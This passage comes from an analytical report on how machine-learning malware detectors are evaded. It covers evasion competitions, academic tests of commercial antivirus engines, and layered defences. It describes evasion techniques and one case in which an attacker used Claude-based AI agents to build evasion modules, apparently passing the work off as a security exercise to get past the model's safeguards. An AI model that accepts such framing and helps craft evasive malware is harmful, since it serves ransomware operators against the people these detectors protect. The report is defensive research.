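Like Ponte and colleagues, Elze argues that attackers can study whatever a product keeps on the customer's computer, and he includes its rules and settings as well as its models. Vendors can encrypt this material or make it hard to follow, but that only delays the attacker. Once language models remove most of the delay, a black-box attack becomes close to a white-box attack.

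Faster analysis does the most damage to vendors that rely on frequent updates to stay ahead of attackers. ESET says it retrains its model every week. If an attacker needs three weeks to analyse a model, customers have stopped using it by the time the analysis is done. If the analysis takes two days, the attacker has five days to exploit the model before ESET replaces it. The same speed-up matters less if the vendor replaces its model every six months, as Cylance did, because the attacker's opportunity grows only from about 23 weeks to nearly 26. This comparison is rough because some weaknesses survive retraining.

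Some protections do not depend on secrecy. Within its stated limits, a monotonic model's guarantee holds even if the attacker has read the whole model. Elze advises organisations to put more weight on measures that would still work if attackers fully understood their endpoint products, such as limiting which programs may run and monitoring user accounts for misuse. He does not call endpoint products worthless.

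Vendors can use language models too, and Elze concedes that they have every technical advantage. They have the source code, data from customers' computers and the equipment to test changes. He thinks attackers will still be faster, because they can use a weakness within days of finding it, while a vendor may need weeks or months to test a fix and deliver it to every customer.

Cylance's cloud fix took three days, but by Skylight's account, home users were still exposed after seven weeks. A vendor can repair its own servers faster than it can change software on customers' machines.

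Microsoft already uses AI to reverse-engineer suspicious programs. In *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, it says its system was the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular piece of malware from an advanced hacking group. Such analysis helps a vendor recognise malware sooner, but it does not find weaknesses in the vendor's own detector. It also gives attackers something new to evade. Fetterman (2026) reported in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a post for Cisco's research group Talos, that malware authors are developing ways to obstruct or defeat automated AI analysis.

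### An attacker's own test laboratory

Criminals have begun to use AI tools to test malware against endpoint products. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published by the British vendor Sophos in mid-2026, described one such attacker. The attacker set up separate computers to test malware against Sophos's and CrowdStrike's products, and the project also targeted Microsoft Defender. AI agents, at least one of which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, helped write code, run tests and revise what failed, while people directed the work and reviewed the results. Sophos linked the project to known ransomware attacks and data theft, and thought the attacker had probably called the project a security exercise to get around Claude's safeguards.

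The attacker developed nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 evasion techniques. At first the AI agents reported that most of them failed. After several rounds of changes, the project's records reported almost universal success against the endpoint products. Sophos found that the logged output did not necessarily support this result, and could not explain the discrepancy.

Sophos's doubts about the result are reasonable, although it had an interest in doubting it because its own product was one of the targets. The investigation began when files from the attacker's test folder set off Sophos alerts, so the product had detected at least some of the activity. The case shows that a real attacker was adapting malware to specific products and had AI tools to speed up the work, but not how often the malware got through.

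### Why published bypasses do not give a failure rate

One well-documented bypass disproves a claim that nobody can evade a product. It can also show why the product failed and whether the vendor's repair worked. But buyers cannot use a list of published bypasses to estimate how often products fail, because researchers rarely publish failed attacks.

Suppose researchers publish eight bypasses in a year but none of their failed attempts. They might have succeeded in 40% of 20 attempts or 4% of 200. The products would be far harder to bypass in the second case, but the public would see the same eight reports.

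Researchers' choice of targets also distorts the record. Skylight picked Cylance partly because Cylance's product was easier to obtain than CrowdStrike's. A product with no published bypasses may be robust, or researchers may never have obtained a copy, so counting bypasses is a poor way to compare vendors.

Published cases can also understate the problem, since criminals have good reason to keep a working bypass secret. Sophos notes in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) that it could study the attacker's test laboratory only because the attacker had left the tools on a device that Sophos could examine. The company thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can prove. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* records another rare discovery, of web pages in a commercial phishing detector's logs that were built to fool it. Even logs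 like these are incomplete, because an attack that fully fools a detector may leave nothing there to attract attention.

These distortions work in opposite directions, but nobody knows their size, so they may not cancel out. To estimate how often products fail, testers would have to choose the products and malicious files in advance, attack every product with similar effort, and publish all results, including failed attacks.

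## Evasion competitions

Evasion competitions remove some of these distortions. The organisers choose the detectors and the malicious files before anyone attacks, set every entrant the same task and count failures as well as successes. The best known, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), ran four times between 2019 and 2022. Its targets were research models and defences built for the contest, so its scores are evidence about static detectors, not finished products.

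### 2019: three open models

Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, a US endpoint vendor, proposed the contest to the testing company MRG Effitas in 2018. They launched it with the sandbox maker VMRay on 9 August 2019 at the DEF CON hacking conference, according to GlobeNewswire's *Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay Partner on Machine Learning Static Evasion Contest* (2019). Endgame said the contest was unrelated to Skylight's disclosure of the Cylance bypass three weeks earlier.

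Endgame, which later joined Elastic, published the rules in *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. Entrants received 50 working malware files and complete copies of three models, so this was a white-box test. The models were the EMBER decision-tree model; MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes; and a version of MalConv restricted to evidence of malice, much like a monotonic model. Endgame set the thresholds so that every model detected all 50 files at the start.

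An altered file earned one point for each model it evaded, provided that it still worked. To check this, the organisers ran it in a sandbox and compared the traces it left with those of the original. The maximum score was therefore

50 files × 3 models = 150 points

MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered and 11 bypassed at least one model. William Fleshman reached 150 points on 28 August, 19 days after the launch, and won a graphics card. A team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil also reached 150 points and took second place, according to its research group, SECRET (2020). ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* gives a provisional score of 133 for the company's chief product officer, Jakub Debski. Microsoft (2020) later wrote that "dozens of other researchers" had achieved high scores, which does not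 fit MRG Effitas' count of 11.

The scoring system rejected working files, accepted broken ones and wrongly led some entrants to believe they had the maximum score. The organisers examined Fleshman's result for several days before confirming it, so it is more reliable than the live scoreboard.

Nobody had claimed that these models were sound, and Endgame warned that none was fit for a real product. It said that the two neural networks flagged more than half of harmless files as malicious at the contest's thresholds. In *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019), the Paraná team tested the models on the programs in a fresh copy of Windows. MalConv flagged 71% of them, the restricted version 88% and EMBER none. A real product would need higher thresholds to avoid so many false alarms, and the neural networks would then be easier to evade.

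Ceschin and colleagues found that adding enough harmless content got a substantial number of files past each of the three models, including the restricted version of MalConv, which was designed to resist this attack. A fully monotonic model should have prevented it. Endgame also sold its own static detector, MalwareScore, but did not offer it as a target.

### 2020: defenders join the contest

By 2020 Anderson was at Microsoft, and his fellow organiser Zoltan Balazs was at CUJO AI, which sells security software to internet providers. The two companies ran the second contest with VMRay and MRG Effitas. This time, outsiders could also build the defences. Each defence had to detect at least 90% of malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%, measured on files its builders had not seen. It also had to respond within five seconds. Only two teams submitted a qualifying defence, and the organisers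 added EMBER as a third target.

Attackers had from 6 August to 18 September to get 50 new files past the three defences. They saw only a verdict of malicious or harmless. The maximum score was again 150, but ties now went to the entrant who sent the fewest queries to the models. The top prize was $2,500 in Microsoft cloud credit.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered and five got a working file past at least one model. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Paraná team reached 150 points on 6 September, a month after the start. Ryan Reeves overtook them in the final hours by using fewer queries. The organisers then found that for the last five days their system had accepted every file as working, even files that crashed. After the correction, the Paraná team won. The next two teams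 had 47 and 44 points.

The winners used 741 queries to achieve 150 bypasses with 50 files, which is 4.94 queries per bypass and about 15 per file. Their paper, *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020), describes this as fewer than five queries per sample and suggests that so few attempts might go unnoticed in a real attack. Since each file actually took about 15 queries, the attack would have been somewhat easier to notice than the paper suggests.

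They also knew more than a typical black-box attacker, because EMBER was public and they had built the second defence themselves. Only the third was unfamiliar. They could check in their own sandbox that altered files still worked before submitting them.

### How well PEberus held up

The third defence, PEberus, came from the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany and won the defenders' prize. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) explains that PEberus flagged a file if any one of its parts raised an alarm. The parts included four variants of the EMBER model, a monotonic model, signatures of known malware and checks for content in places that a program does not use. PEberus also kept a record of the files it had caught and flagged any new file that closely resembled one. This was meant to stop attackers who keep making small changes and trying again.

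PEberus was effective against old attacks. When the Paraná team first tried one of its 2019 methods, none of the 50 files got past PEberus, while 36 got past EMBER and eight got past the team's own defence.

The organisers then ranked the three defences on the altered files that still worked and had got past at least one of them. Of these files, 23% got past PEberus, 58% got past the Paraná team's defence and 94% got past EMBER.

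The 23% combines attackers of very different ability. One entrant's method got 18% of the files past PEberus, and another's got none past it. The Paraná team eventually succeeded with all 50, so the robust detection rate on these files was

R = 0/50 = 0%

PEberus was still a much better defence than EMBER, because it stopped most of its attackers. It failed against the one team that found its weakness. Quiring and colleagues explain that PEberus could not detect encrypted malicious content, because it never ran the files. They left out that step because of the five-second limit. The rules therefore excluded a defence that commercial products can use and that might have helped.

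In another respect, the rules were generous to defenders, because they allowed a false positive rate of 1%, far more than a vendor could accept. The record of earlier files also helps only if the attacker has to send queries to the defender. Skylight didn't have to, because it had its own copy of Cylance's product.

The Paraná team's defence shows that a test on old attacks can be misleading. Before the contest, it detected 88.91% of 594 altered files left over from 2019, which the team considered a good result, but those files had not been designed to beat this defence. When the team attacked it directly, all 50 files evaded detection.

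Afterwards the team retrained the model with the 2019 files. The retrained model caught all 50 of the new altered files, but its false positive rate on clean Windows programs rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. CrowdStrike had reported a gain from similar training without extra false alarms, using files altered by its own tools. The Paraná team had designed its malware to resemble an ordinary Windows program, and the retrained model could no longer distinguish the two.

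### Effects on real antivirus engines

The altered files also evaded some commercial antivirus engines, which the contests did not target. In 2019 the Paraná team, Ceschin and colleagues, uploaded the original and altered files to VirusTotal. They found that fewer engines detected the altered version for all 50 files, and that for some files the detection rate fell by almost half.

Detection fell again in 2020. The team's paper details the results for two files on five engines whose makers advertise machine learning: CrowdStrike, Cylance, Cynet, Elastic and Palo Alto Networks. All five flagged both original files. CrowdStrike and Cylance still flagged the altered version of the first file, and only Elastic flagged the altered version of the second. The team chose these files because they had the smallest and largest effects on antivirus engines overall, so the results can't be used to rank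 the five vendors.

CUJO AI ran its own check on the first ten files of the 2020 contest. On average, 79% of engines detected the originals and 62% detected the winners' versions, or about 12 fewer detections per file on a service with roughly 70 engines. Detection fell almost as far, to 65%, when Balazs only added meaningless data to the originals. Most of the drop may therefore have come from signatures that no longer matched, rather than from fooling machine-learning models. Another simple trick, also not aimed at machine learning, cut detection to 53%.

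MRG Effitas also found mixed results in 2019. Traditional signature scanning still caught most files altered by the simplest method, but another method fooled some commercial machine-learning engines.

These side results suggest that the contests' findings are relevant beyond simplified models, but they are weak evidence about whole products because VirusTotal runs only some of each product's layers. Academic researchers have since studied commercial engines under more controlled conditions.

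### 2021: six defences and a phishing track

Microsoft sponsored the third contest, which CUJO AI ran with help from VMRay, MRG Effitas and Nvidia. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) gives the contest's dates as 6 August to 17 September. More than 120 people registered.

The malware track had six defences and 50 files, for a maximum of 300 points. The rules banned the kind of disguise that had won in 2020. Entrants could send unlimited queries but had to wait an hour between the sandbox tests that checked whether their files still worked. Alejandro Mosquera, who came second in both attack and defence, gives the results in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*:

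| Attacker | Evasions (out of 300) | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Paraná team | 196 | 600 |
| Mosquera | 167 | 3,004 |
| Third place | 115 | 55,701 |

For the first time, nobody got a perfect score. The winners needed about three queries per evasion, compared with five in 2020. The third-placed entrant needed 484, so a limit on queries would have hurt this entrant far more than the winners.

The Paraná team also won the defence track. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers evaded the best defences less than 0.2% of the time, across almost 90,000 submissions. Mosquera's count of 162 evasions for the winning defence is consistent with this (162/90,000 = 0.18%). But the 90,000 include every failed attempt, so the evasion rate falls when attackers submit many useless versions of a file. CUJO AI also reports that the top contestants got between 25 and 32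 of the 50 files past all six defences. Even the best defence therefore missed some version of at least 32 files, so its robust detection rate was at most 18/50, or 36%. The 0.2% also cannot be compared with PEberus's 23%, which left out files that had evaded none of the defences.

Kaspersky, whose staff entered as attackers, also tried ordinary programs such as Notepad and Paint on the six models. The winning defence flagged most of these programs, although it had met the contest's 1% false-positive limit on a hidden set of files. Kaspersky recommended adding more clean files, and suspected that the organisers had drawn the hidden files from the same public dataset that contestants had used for training. If so, the winning defence was robust partly because it flagged almost everything unfamiliar.

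Kaspersky's malware team first tried the kind of transfer attack it had used against its own antivirus model. Five of the six defences still caught the files, and the sixth was a poor detector in general. The team then studied how the defences behaved and found changes to the files that reliably got past four of them. That would have earned about 180 points and second place, but some of the changed files no longer worked properly in the contest's sandbox, and Kaspersky finished sixth. Evasion figures from tests that don't check whether the changed files still work, including Kaspersky's 89% against its own model, may therefore be too high.

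The new phishing track was meant to attract people with little experience of malware. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes ten fake web pages and seven models of increasing difficulty, for a maximum of 70 points. To score, an altered page had to look exactly the same in a browser, which the organisers checked by comparing screenshots, and get a phishing probability below 10% from a model.

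Four of the nine entrants scored 70, and Kaspersky won because it used the fewest queries, 320. The other three used 343, 608 and 9,982. The organisers had needed about 5,000 in their own trial, even though their testers knew something about the models. Submitting all ten pages to all seven models took 70 queries, so Kaspersky used the equivalent of fewer than five full attempts.

The 10% limit made this result more impressive, because Kaspersky found that four of the seven models scored even genuine pages, such as Wikipedia's, well above it. But the models used only a page's code, and Kaspersky noted that real anti-phishing products do not rely on code alone.

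### 2022: face recognition replaces malware

In 2022 CUJO AI, Microsoft and two AI security companies, Adversa AI and Robust Intelligence, ran the contest without a malware track. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) says the malware track might return. The organisers improved the phishing models by training some of them on the structure of the page after a browser had processed it, and found that the previous year's attacks no longer worked. Biagio Montaruli won the phishing track with new attacks. Entrants sent a total of 78,214 phishing queries, and the number of queries no longer affected the ranking.

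In the face-recognition track, entrants altered photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would mistake each person for each of the other nine. This made 90 tasks, each worth up to one point depending on the model's confidence in the wrong identity. Alexander Meinke won $3,000 with 89.999912 points, and the runner-up had 89.999494, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022). The entrants sent 891,640 queries in total.

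Contestants could earn near-perfect scores even if their changes to the faces were visible. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022) promised points for altered faces that looked identical to the originals, but the final ranking ignored similarity. Meinke scored only about 54 on the separate similarity measure. Jérôme Rony had the highest similarity score, about 61, and used only a few hundred queries, but came fourth with 89.98 points for confidence.

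### 2025: robust Android malware detection

A later contest returned to malware, this time on Android phones. Researchers led by the University of Cagliari organised it for the IEEE SaTML machine-learning security conference in April 2025. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* (Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) asked entrants to build a detector, run the organisers' attack code on it and submit the results, and nobody attacked the detectors by hand. Other contests now cover language models. AI developers run public challenges on their own systems, and IEEE SaTML's *Anti-BAD Challenge* (2025), an official contest for the 2026 conference, covers hidden backdoors in such models.

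The main Android track represented each app by about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a particular permission. The attack had access to the detector's scores and could change up to 100 features. Detectors had to keep their false positive rate at or below 1%. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report detection rates for their winning entry and two older baseline detectors, one of which, SecSVM, was designed to resist evasion.

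| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

DeepTrust passes an app through a sequence of differently trained models, so an attacker who fools one may still have to fool the next. Its makers say it beat the closest competitor by up to 266%. That figure is correct, since DeepTrust detected 19.9% of malicious apps under the strongest attack and the competitor detected 5.4%, but about four out of five malicious apps still got past DeepTrust.

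This track may exaggerate what attackers can do, because it used altered features rather than altered apps, and some combinations of features may be impossible in a working app. A second track used real apps altered without knowledge of the detector. DeepTrust, which its makers tested on this track outside the official ranking, still detected 77.7%, while the best official entry fell from 59.2% to 35.8%. This result is encouraging for DeepTrust, but the test did not include an attacker who studies its sequence of models to design an attack against it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, argue that a lack of thorough testing methods limits knowledge of how robust such defences are.

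The third track measured how well detectors trained on apps from 2017–2019 performed on apps from 2020–2022. DREBIN came first, with an average accuracy score of 0.793 out of 1, just ahead of DeepTrust's 0.782. This test partly overlaps with direct attacks, since *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on Android detectors, notes that malware authors change their software over time partly to avoid detection. Even so, DREBIN caught nothing under the strongest direct attack.

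## Academic measurements on commercial detection engines

The contests targeted research models and checked commercial engines only in passing. Academic researchers have tested commercial engines more systematically, with hundreds of malicious files at a time. They report evasion rates from zero to more than 98%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team attacked and how it counted evasions.

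### Random changes to known malware

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) compared four commercial antivirus products with two research models. They chose products that were not marketed as mainly machine learning, and licence terms barred them from naming any. One research model was MalConv, a neural network that was later a target in the 2019 contest. The other looked for telltale short byte sequences.

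The main test used 1,000 malicious files. A program made up to ten random changes to each file that should not have affected what the file did, stopping once the detector missed it. The changes weren't designed to fool any particular product, but each product still missed between 130 and 783 of the files. Only three files evaded the byte-sequence model, and 20 evaded MalConv.

The products had already missed some malware before anyone changed it. On a larger set of about 40,000 malicious files, the product with 783 evasions had the best ordinary detection rate of the four, 99.5%. The product with 130 evasions had a rate of 80.5%. If those rates also held for the 1,000 files, the robust detection rates were at most

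R = (995 − 783)/1,000 ≈ 21%

R = (805 − 130)/1,000 ≈ 68%

A buyer who went by the ordinary detection rate would have picked the product that did worst once the files changed.

Fleshman and colleagues concluded that machine learning may be better than traditional antivirus at catching altered malware. Their results support this for random changes, but the comparison favoured the research models, which flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of harmless files. A detector that flags so many harmless files is harder to evade. The random changes were also a mild test. A year later, contestants with a full copy of a MalConv model got all 50 contest files past it.

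The research models also did badly when the researchers added malicious code to 13,560 harmless programs. Three of the products flagged about 1% of the altered programs, and the fourth flagged 32.9%. The research models flagged 15.3% and 18.8%, but they had wrongly flagged nearly all of those programs before the code was added. A model trained on examples of this attack could tell altered programs from unaltered ones with 97.6% accuracy. The original models had failed because their training data contained too few such files. Fleshman and colleagues argued that traditional products have an advantage here, because a vendor can write a signature for a new attack without waiting to collect training data.

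The researchers had switched off any cloud feature that could upload their files, so the products ran without some of their usual protection.

### Nine leading products in 2020

In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) tested a more deliberate attack. Their program searched for changes that lowered a file's score on a decision-tree model trained on the EMBER data. To try this as a transfer attack on commercial engines, they uploaded 200 malicious files to VirusTotal in three versions: the original, a copy with random data added, and a copy with the optimised changes.

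On average, 46.6 of the 70 engines flagged an original file, 40.8 flagged the copy with random data and 34.5 flagged the optimised copy. The researchers also gave separate detection rates for nine unnamed products, all included in the research firm Gartner's 2019 comparison of endpoint products.

| Product | Original files | Random data added | Optimised attack | Total fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
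| 1 | 93.5% | 85.5% | 30.5% | 63.0 |
| 2 | 85.0% | 78.0% | 68.0% | 17.0 |
| 3 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 43.5% | 41.5 |
| 4 | 84.0% | 83.5% | 63.0% | 21.0 |
| 5 | 83.5% | 79.0% | 73.0% | 10.5 |
| 6 | 83.5% | 82.5% | 69.5% | 14.0 |
| 7 | 83.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% | 31.0 |
| 8 | 76.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% | 16.0 |
| 9 | 67.0% | 54.5% | 16.5% | 50.5 |
| Mean | 82.4% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 29.4 |

The mean detection rate fell by 29.4 points, and random data alone accounted for 11.8 of them:

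(82.4 − 70.6)/(82.4 − 53.0) = 11.8/29.4 ≈ 40%

About 40% of the fall therefore needed no intelligence at all.

That average depends heavily on products 3 and 7, which lost 39 and 29 points to random data and only about two more each to the optimised attack. One would expect this if they recognised many of the files by an exact match, which any change would break. Without them, random data accounts for only 20% of the fall. Product 1, by contrast, lost 8 points to random data and another 55 to the optimised attack. Demetrio and colleagues suspect that some of the products used static machine-learning detectors as a first line of defence, which would make them vulnerable to an attack built against a similar model.

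The products varied widely. Product 5 missed at least 13% of the files it had detected at first (10.5/83.5), product 1 at least 67% and product 9 at least 75%. These are minimums because an engine may also have started to flag a few files it had missed before. As in the 2018 study, the product with the highest ordinary detection rate did badly under attack, finishing second from last.

Small differences in the table mean little, because with 200 files, chance alone can move a detection rate near 50% by about seven points in either direction. The random copies also contained a fairly small, fixed amount of extra data, while the optimised attack usually added several times as much in the researchers' other experiments. Some of the remaining 60% of the fall could therefore be due to the amount of data added. This is probably a minor factor, since larger amounts of random data barely affected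 the two research models the team attacked.

### What VirusTotal measures

VirusTotal saves researchers from buying and installing dozens of products, but the engine a vendor supplies to the service can differ from the product the vendor sells. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* warns that these engines may run with different settings, for instance without the cloud service that runs suspicious files and watches their behaviour. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided VirusTotal for their tests because the service strongly advises against using it to compare antivirus products.

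These differences can make products look weaker than they are. A file that an engine misses on VirusTotal counts as a failure, but on a customer's computer the product would get another chance when the program started to run. Let d be the engine's detection rate and s the share of its missed files that the product's other layers would catch. The whole product then detects

d + s(1 − d)

If s were 50%, the mean detection rate in Demetrio and colleagues' table would be 91.2% for the original files and 76.5% after the optimised attack, a fall of 14.7 points instead of 29.4. If s were 90%, the rates would be 98.2% and 95.3%, and the attack would hardly matter. The same s can reasonably be used for original and altered files, since the changes do not affect what a program does when it runs. But s cannot be estimated from VirusTotal results. Measuring it requires testing the complete product, which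 some university researchers have tried with EDR.

VirusTotal results can also overstate a product's performance if the vendor chooses stricter settings there than its customers use.

But the use of VirusTotal cannot fully explain the high evasion rates. Fleshman and colleagues did not use it, because its terms also prohibited their kind of comparison, and they still got between 13% and 78% of their files past the four products.

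### Five methods against the same engines

Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, measured how much results depend on the attack method. They took 530 malicious files that all of their chosen engines detected, altered them with five published methods and submitted them to VirusTotal. They chose ten products but reported nine because two gave identical results. Engines on VirusTotal are therefore not all independent, so a file that evades twelve of them may have evaded fewer than twelve different detectors.

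The five methods had average evasion rates of 0.68%, 1.21%, 1.27%, 10.92% and 44.11%. A vendor could truthfully report that its engine had withstood three published attacks almost perfectly, even though the best method would have evaded that engine between 19.02% and 67.23% of the time. When the researchers applied the best method again to the files that had failed to evade detection, its average rose to about 58%.

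The 44.11% may be too high, because the researchers did not report running the altered files to check that they still worked. The best method also rebuilt much of each file's structure as a side effect, which could easily have broken some of the files.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports results from a later attack program that some of the same researchers built, meant to produce only working files. The program evaded the old EMBER model 53.84% of the time but the commercial engines on VirusTotal only 2.31% of the time. With changes chosen at random, it evaded the commercial engines 11.65% of the time. This program and the earlier one used different sets of changes, so the gap between 44% and these lower rates has more than one possible cause. Still, the gap is another reason to distrust evasion rates from studies that did not check whether the files worked.

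The success of random choices also shows that what the program had learned about the EMBER model was useless, or even harmful, against commercial engines.

### Attacks that used the products' own verdicts

Ling and colleagues attacked products directly. They set up five products on a separate machine, and their program, MalGuise, submitted altered files to each one and used its verdicts to decide what to try next. They also named the products, which is rare in this literature. Of the 1,000 files in the test, these are the shares of initially detected files that evaded each product:

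| Product | MalGuise | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 11.29% | 13.36% |
| ClamAV | 31.94% | 32.33% |
| Comodo | 36.00% | 36.36% |
| McAfee | 48.81% | 52.49% |
| Microsoft Defender ATP | 70.63% | 74.97% |

The paper summarises these results as a range of 11.29% to 74.97% across five commercial products. The low end comes from the standard version and the high end from the tuned one. Only four of the five products are commercial, because ClamAV is free and open source.

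Defender ATP was an earlier name for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which Kyle Avery's language model evaded about 8% of the time in 2025. That figure is not comparable to Ling and colleagues' because Avery counted single attempts, whereas they could try many versions of each file and counted a success if any version got through.

They did more than most to check that altered files still worked. They ran a sample of the files that had evaded their research models and compared each one's behavior with the original's. Between 91% and 93% behaved the same. If that also held for the files that evaded Defender, the 70.63% evasion rate would drop to about 65%.

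MalGuise does not change what a program does when it runs, and the researchers acknowledge that it would not affect detectors based on behaviour. The figures therefore measure how well the products judged the files by their contents, not how often the malware would have done damage on a protected computer.

The study also helps to explain why commercial engines are easy to evade. Ling and colleagues used the standard version of MalGuise to attack MalConv at two thresholds, changing nothing else. It evaded MalConv 34% of the time when the model was allowed to flag 1% of harmless files, and 97% of the time when the limit was 0.1%. Vendors set even stricter limits on false alarms, which makes their engines easier to evade. The research models in the 2018 study had false positive rates of 8% to 9%, which made them harder to evade.

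Defenses against MalGuise had the same problem. The researchers wrote detection rules with full knowledge of their own attack. One rule caught 97% of the altered files but also flagged 52% of harmless ones. Adding a second rule cut false alarms to 3% but also cut detection to 68%. Retraining three research models on altered files avoided this trade-off but only partly worked. MalGuise's success rate against them fell from 97–99% to 51–83%.

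### Newer models and leading products in 2026

More recent evidence is more favorable to the products. For *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, published in May 2026, two researchers in Prague used five attack programs to produce nearly 78,000 altered files from two collections of malware. Their main test was whether a file evaded the 2018 EMBER model, which had been the standard benchmark for years.

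The old model did terribly. In the first collection, 18,441 of the 18,750 files that it had originally detected evaded it, or 98.35%. In the second, 23,239 of 25,204 did so, or 92.20%. It had not been a good detector of these files in the first place, flagging only 42.1% of the first collection before any changes. Its robust detection rate there was therefore at most

R = 309/44,607 ≈ 0.7%

The EMBER2024 model flagged 97.6% of the same original files. The researchers adapted some of the attack programs to target it directly and describe the programs' success as relatively low, but give no rate. They also selected ten products that had done well in a recent laboratory test and checked their engines on VirusTotal. Most of the ten showed "solid resistance", but some were less resilient, and some other engines on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. The researchers don't give exact rates for these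 engines either.

The way the researchers chose their files probably made the leading products look better. When several attack programs produced a version of the same file, they kept the version that scored best against the old EMBER model, with some allowance for file size. They found that success against that model carried over poorly to leading products and that programs aimed at other models generally did better. They acknowledge that this selection probably reduced the apparent effect of the attacks on the ten products in the second collection. But they also did not check that the altered files still worked, which would tend to make products look worse.

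Another of their experiments shows how little an ordinary test reveals about robustness. They trained a new detector on the first collection, and 26.1% of the altered files evaded it. They then retrained it after replacing 0.5% of the training data with altered malware that they had deliberately labelled harmless, as could happen if a vendor took its labels from another engine that the malware had already evaded. The evasion rate rose to 92.8%, but on ordinary files both detectors scored 0.9960 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines missed malware and false alarms. The collection was small and not very varied, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

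### Better products or badly aimed attacks

The leading products' good results in 2026 could mean that vendors have improved their detectors, or that researchers had tuned their attacks to a model that no longer resembles what vendors sell.

Two tests offer weak evidence of improvement. In Demetrio and colleagues' 2020 test, the attack evaded the nine products at an average rate of at least 36%. The same type of attack averaged 10.92% in Louthánová and colleagues' 2023 test. The evidence is weak because the 2023 team attacked a different research model and used only files that every engine had detected, which were probably easier to recognise.

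The evidence that the attacks were poorly targeted is stronger, because the gap between direct and transfer attacks predates the recent products. Louthánová and colleagues summarise a study that Song and colleagues first released in 2020. When the study's attack targeted the detectors directly, it evaded research models 74% to 97% of the time and commercial products 32% to 48% of the time. Files built to evade the research models evaded commercial products at most 7% of the time, so commercial products were already good at stopping attacks designed for other targets.

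A product's success against one attack is also weak evidence that it will withstand the next. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes a 2024 study that tried several attack programs on two top-rated commercial products. Demetrio and colleagues' attack evaded them 17.33% and 14.93% of the time, while a newer program evaded them 92.63% and 98.52% of the time. The Prague researchers also used the newer program, with one component replaced, but trained it against the EMBER models. None of their programs could consistently evade most of the leading products.

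Poorly targeted attacks therefore probably explain much of the products' success in 2026, though vendors may well have improved too. A better test would run the same direct attack on an old and a current version of one product, but none of these academic studies did that. SE Labs did something similar when it tested several generations of Cylance's model, but it did not use an adaptive attacker.

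*REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, suggests that tests can seriously understate the danger when they reuse files altered to fool a different detector. Its attack program trains on a substitute detector to learn a strategy for choosing changes to a file, then applies that strategy to the real target, which returns only a verdict of malicious or harmless. Against seven Android research detectors, it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. Across 1,764 pairs of substitute and target, reusing the strategy was 82% more successful, in relative terms, than reusing the altered files, which is what the VirusTotal studies mostly did.

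These were research detectors for phones, so the 78.8% is not an estimate for any commercial product. The study also found that training a detector on REPLICANT's attacks cut their success rate to below 17%, even when the attacker could see the model's internals. Training on an older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT.

However, when the researchers updated the hardened detectors with newer apps in the usual way, accuracy recovered but robustness fell. They had to change the update process to preserve both. Vendors that retrain often, such as ESET, could therefore lose some robustness to adaptive attackers when they update their detectors to keep up with new malware.

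### Detectors with several stages

None of these studies shows how much the other layers of a product help. Ponte and colleagues tried to measure this in September 2026 with their own three-stage detector, which combines signatures, a static detector and a behaviour stage. They built 37 versions of it and attacked them with altered copies of 700 malicious files, under four assumptions about what the attacker knew.

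The signatures were surprisingly important. In the most robust version, they stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, even though they determined the verdict on only about 13% of ordinary files. This was partly because the attacks sometimes added material that happened to match a signature. When the attacker knew the signatures and could avoid such matches, the signatures stopped only about 25% of the attacks.

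The behaviour stage helped against attacks only if the researchers had trained it on all of their data. In the version that was fastest to train, they gave it only the cases that were difficult for the earlier stages. That version detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, as good as many versions that took longer to train. But under attack, its behaviour stage stopped almost none of the malware that had got past the first two stages. The most robust version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others, because it sent nearly every harmless program through all three stages.

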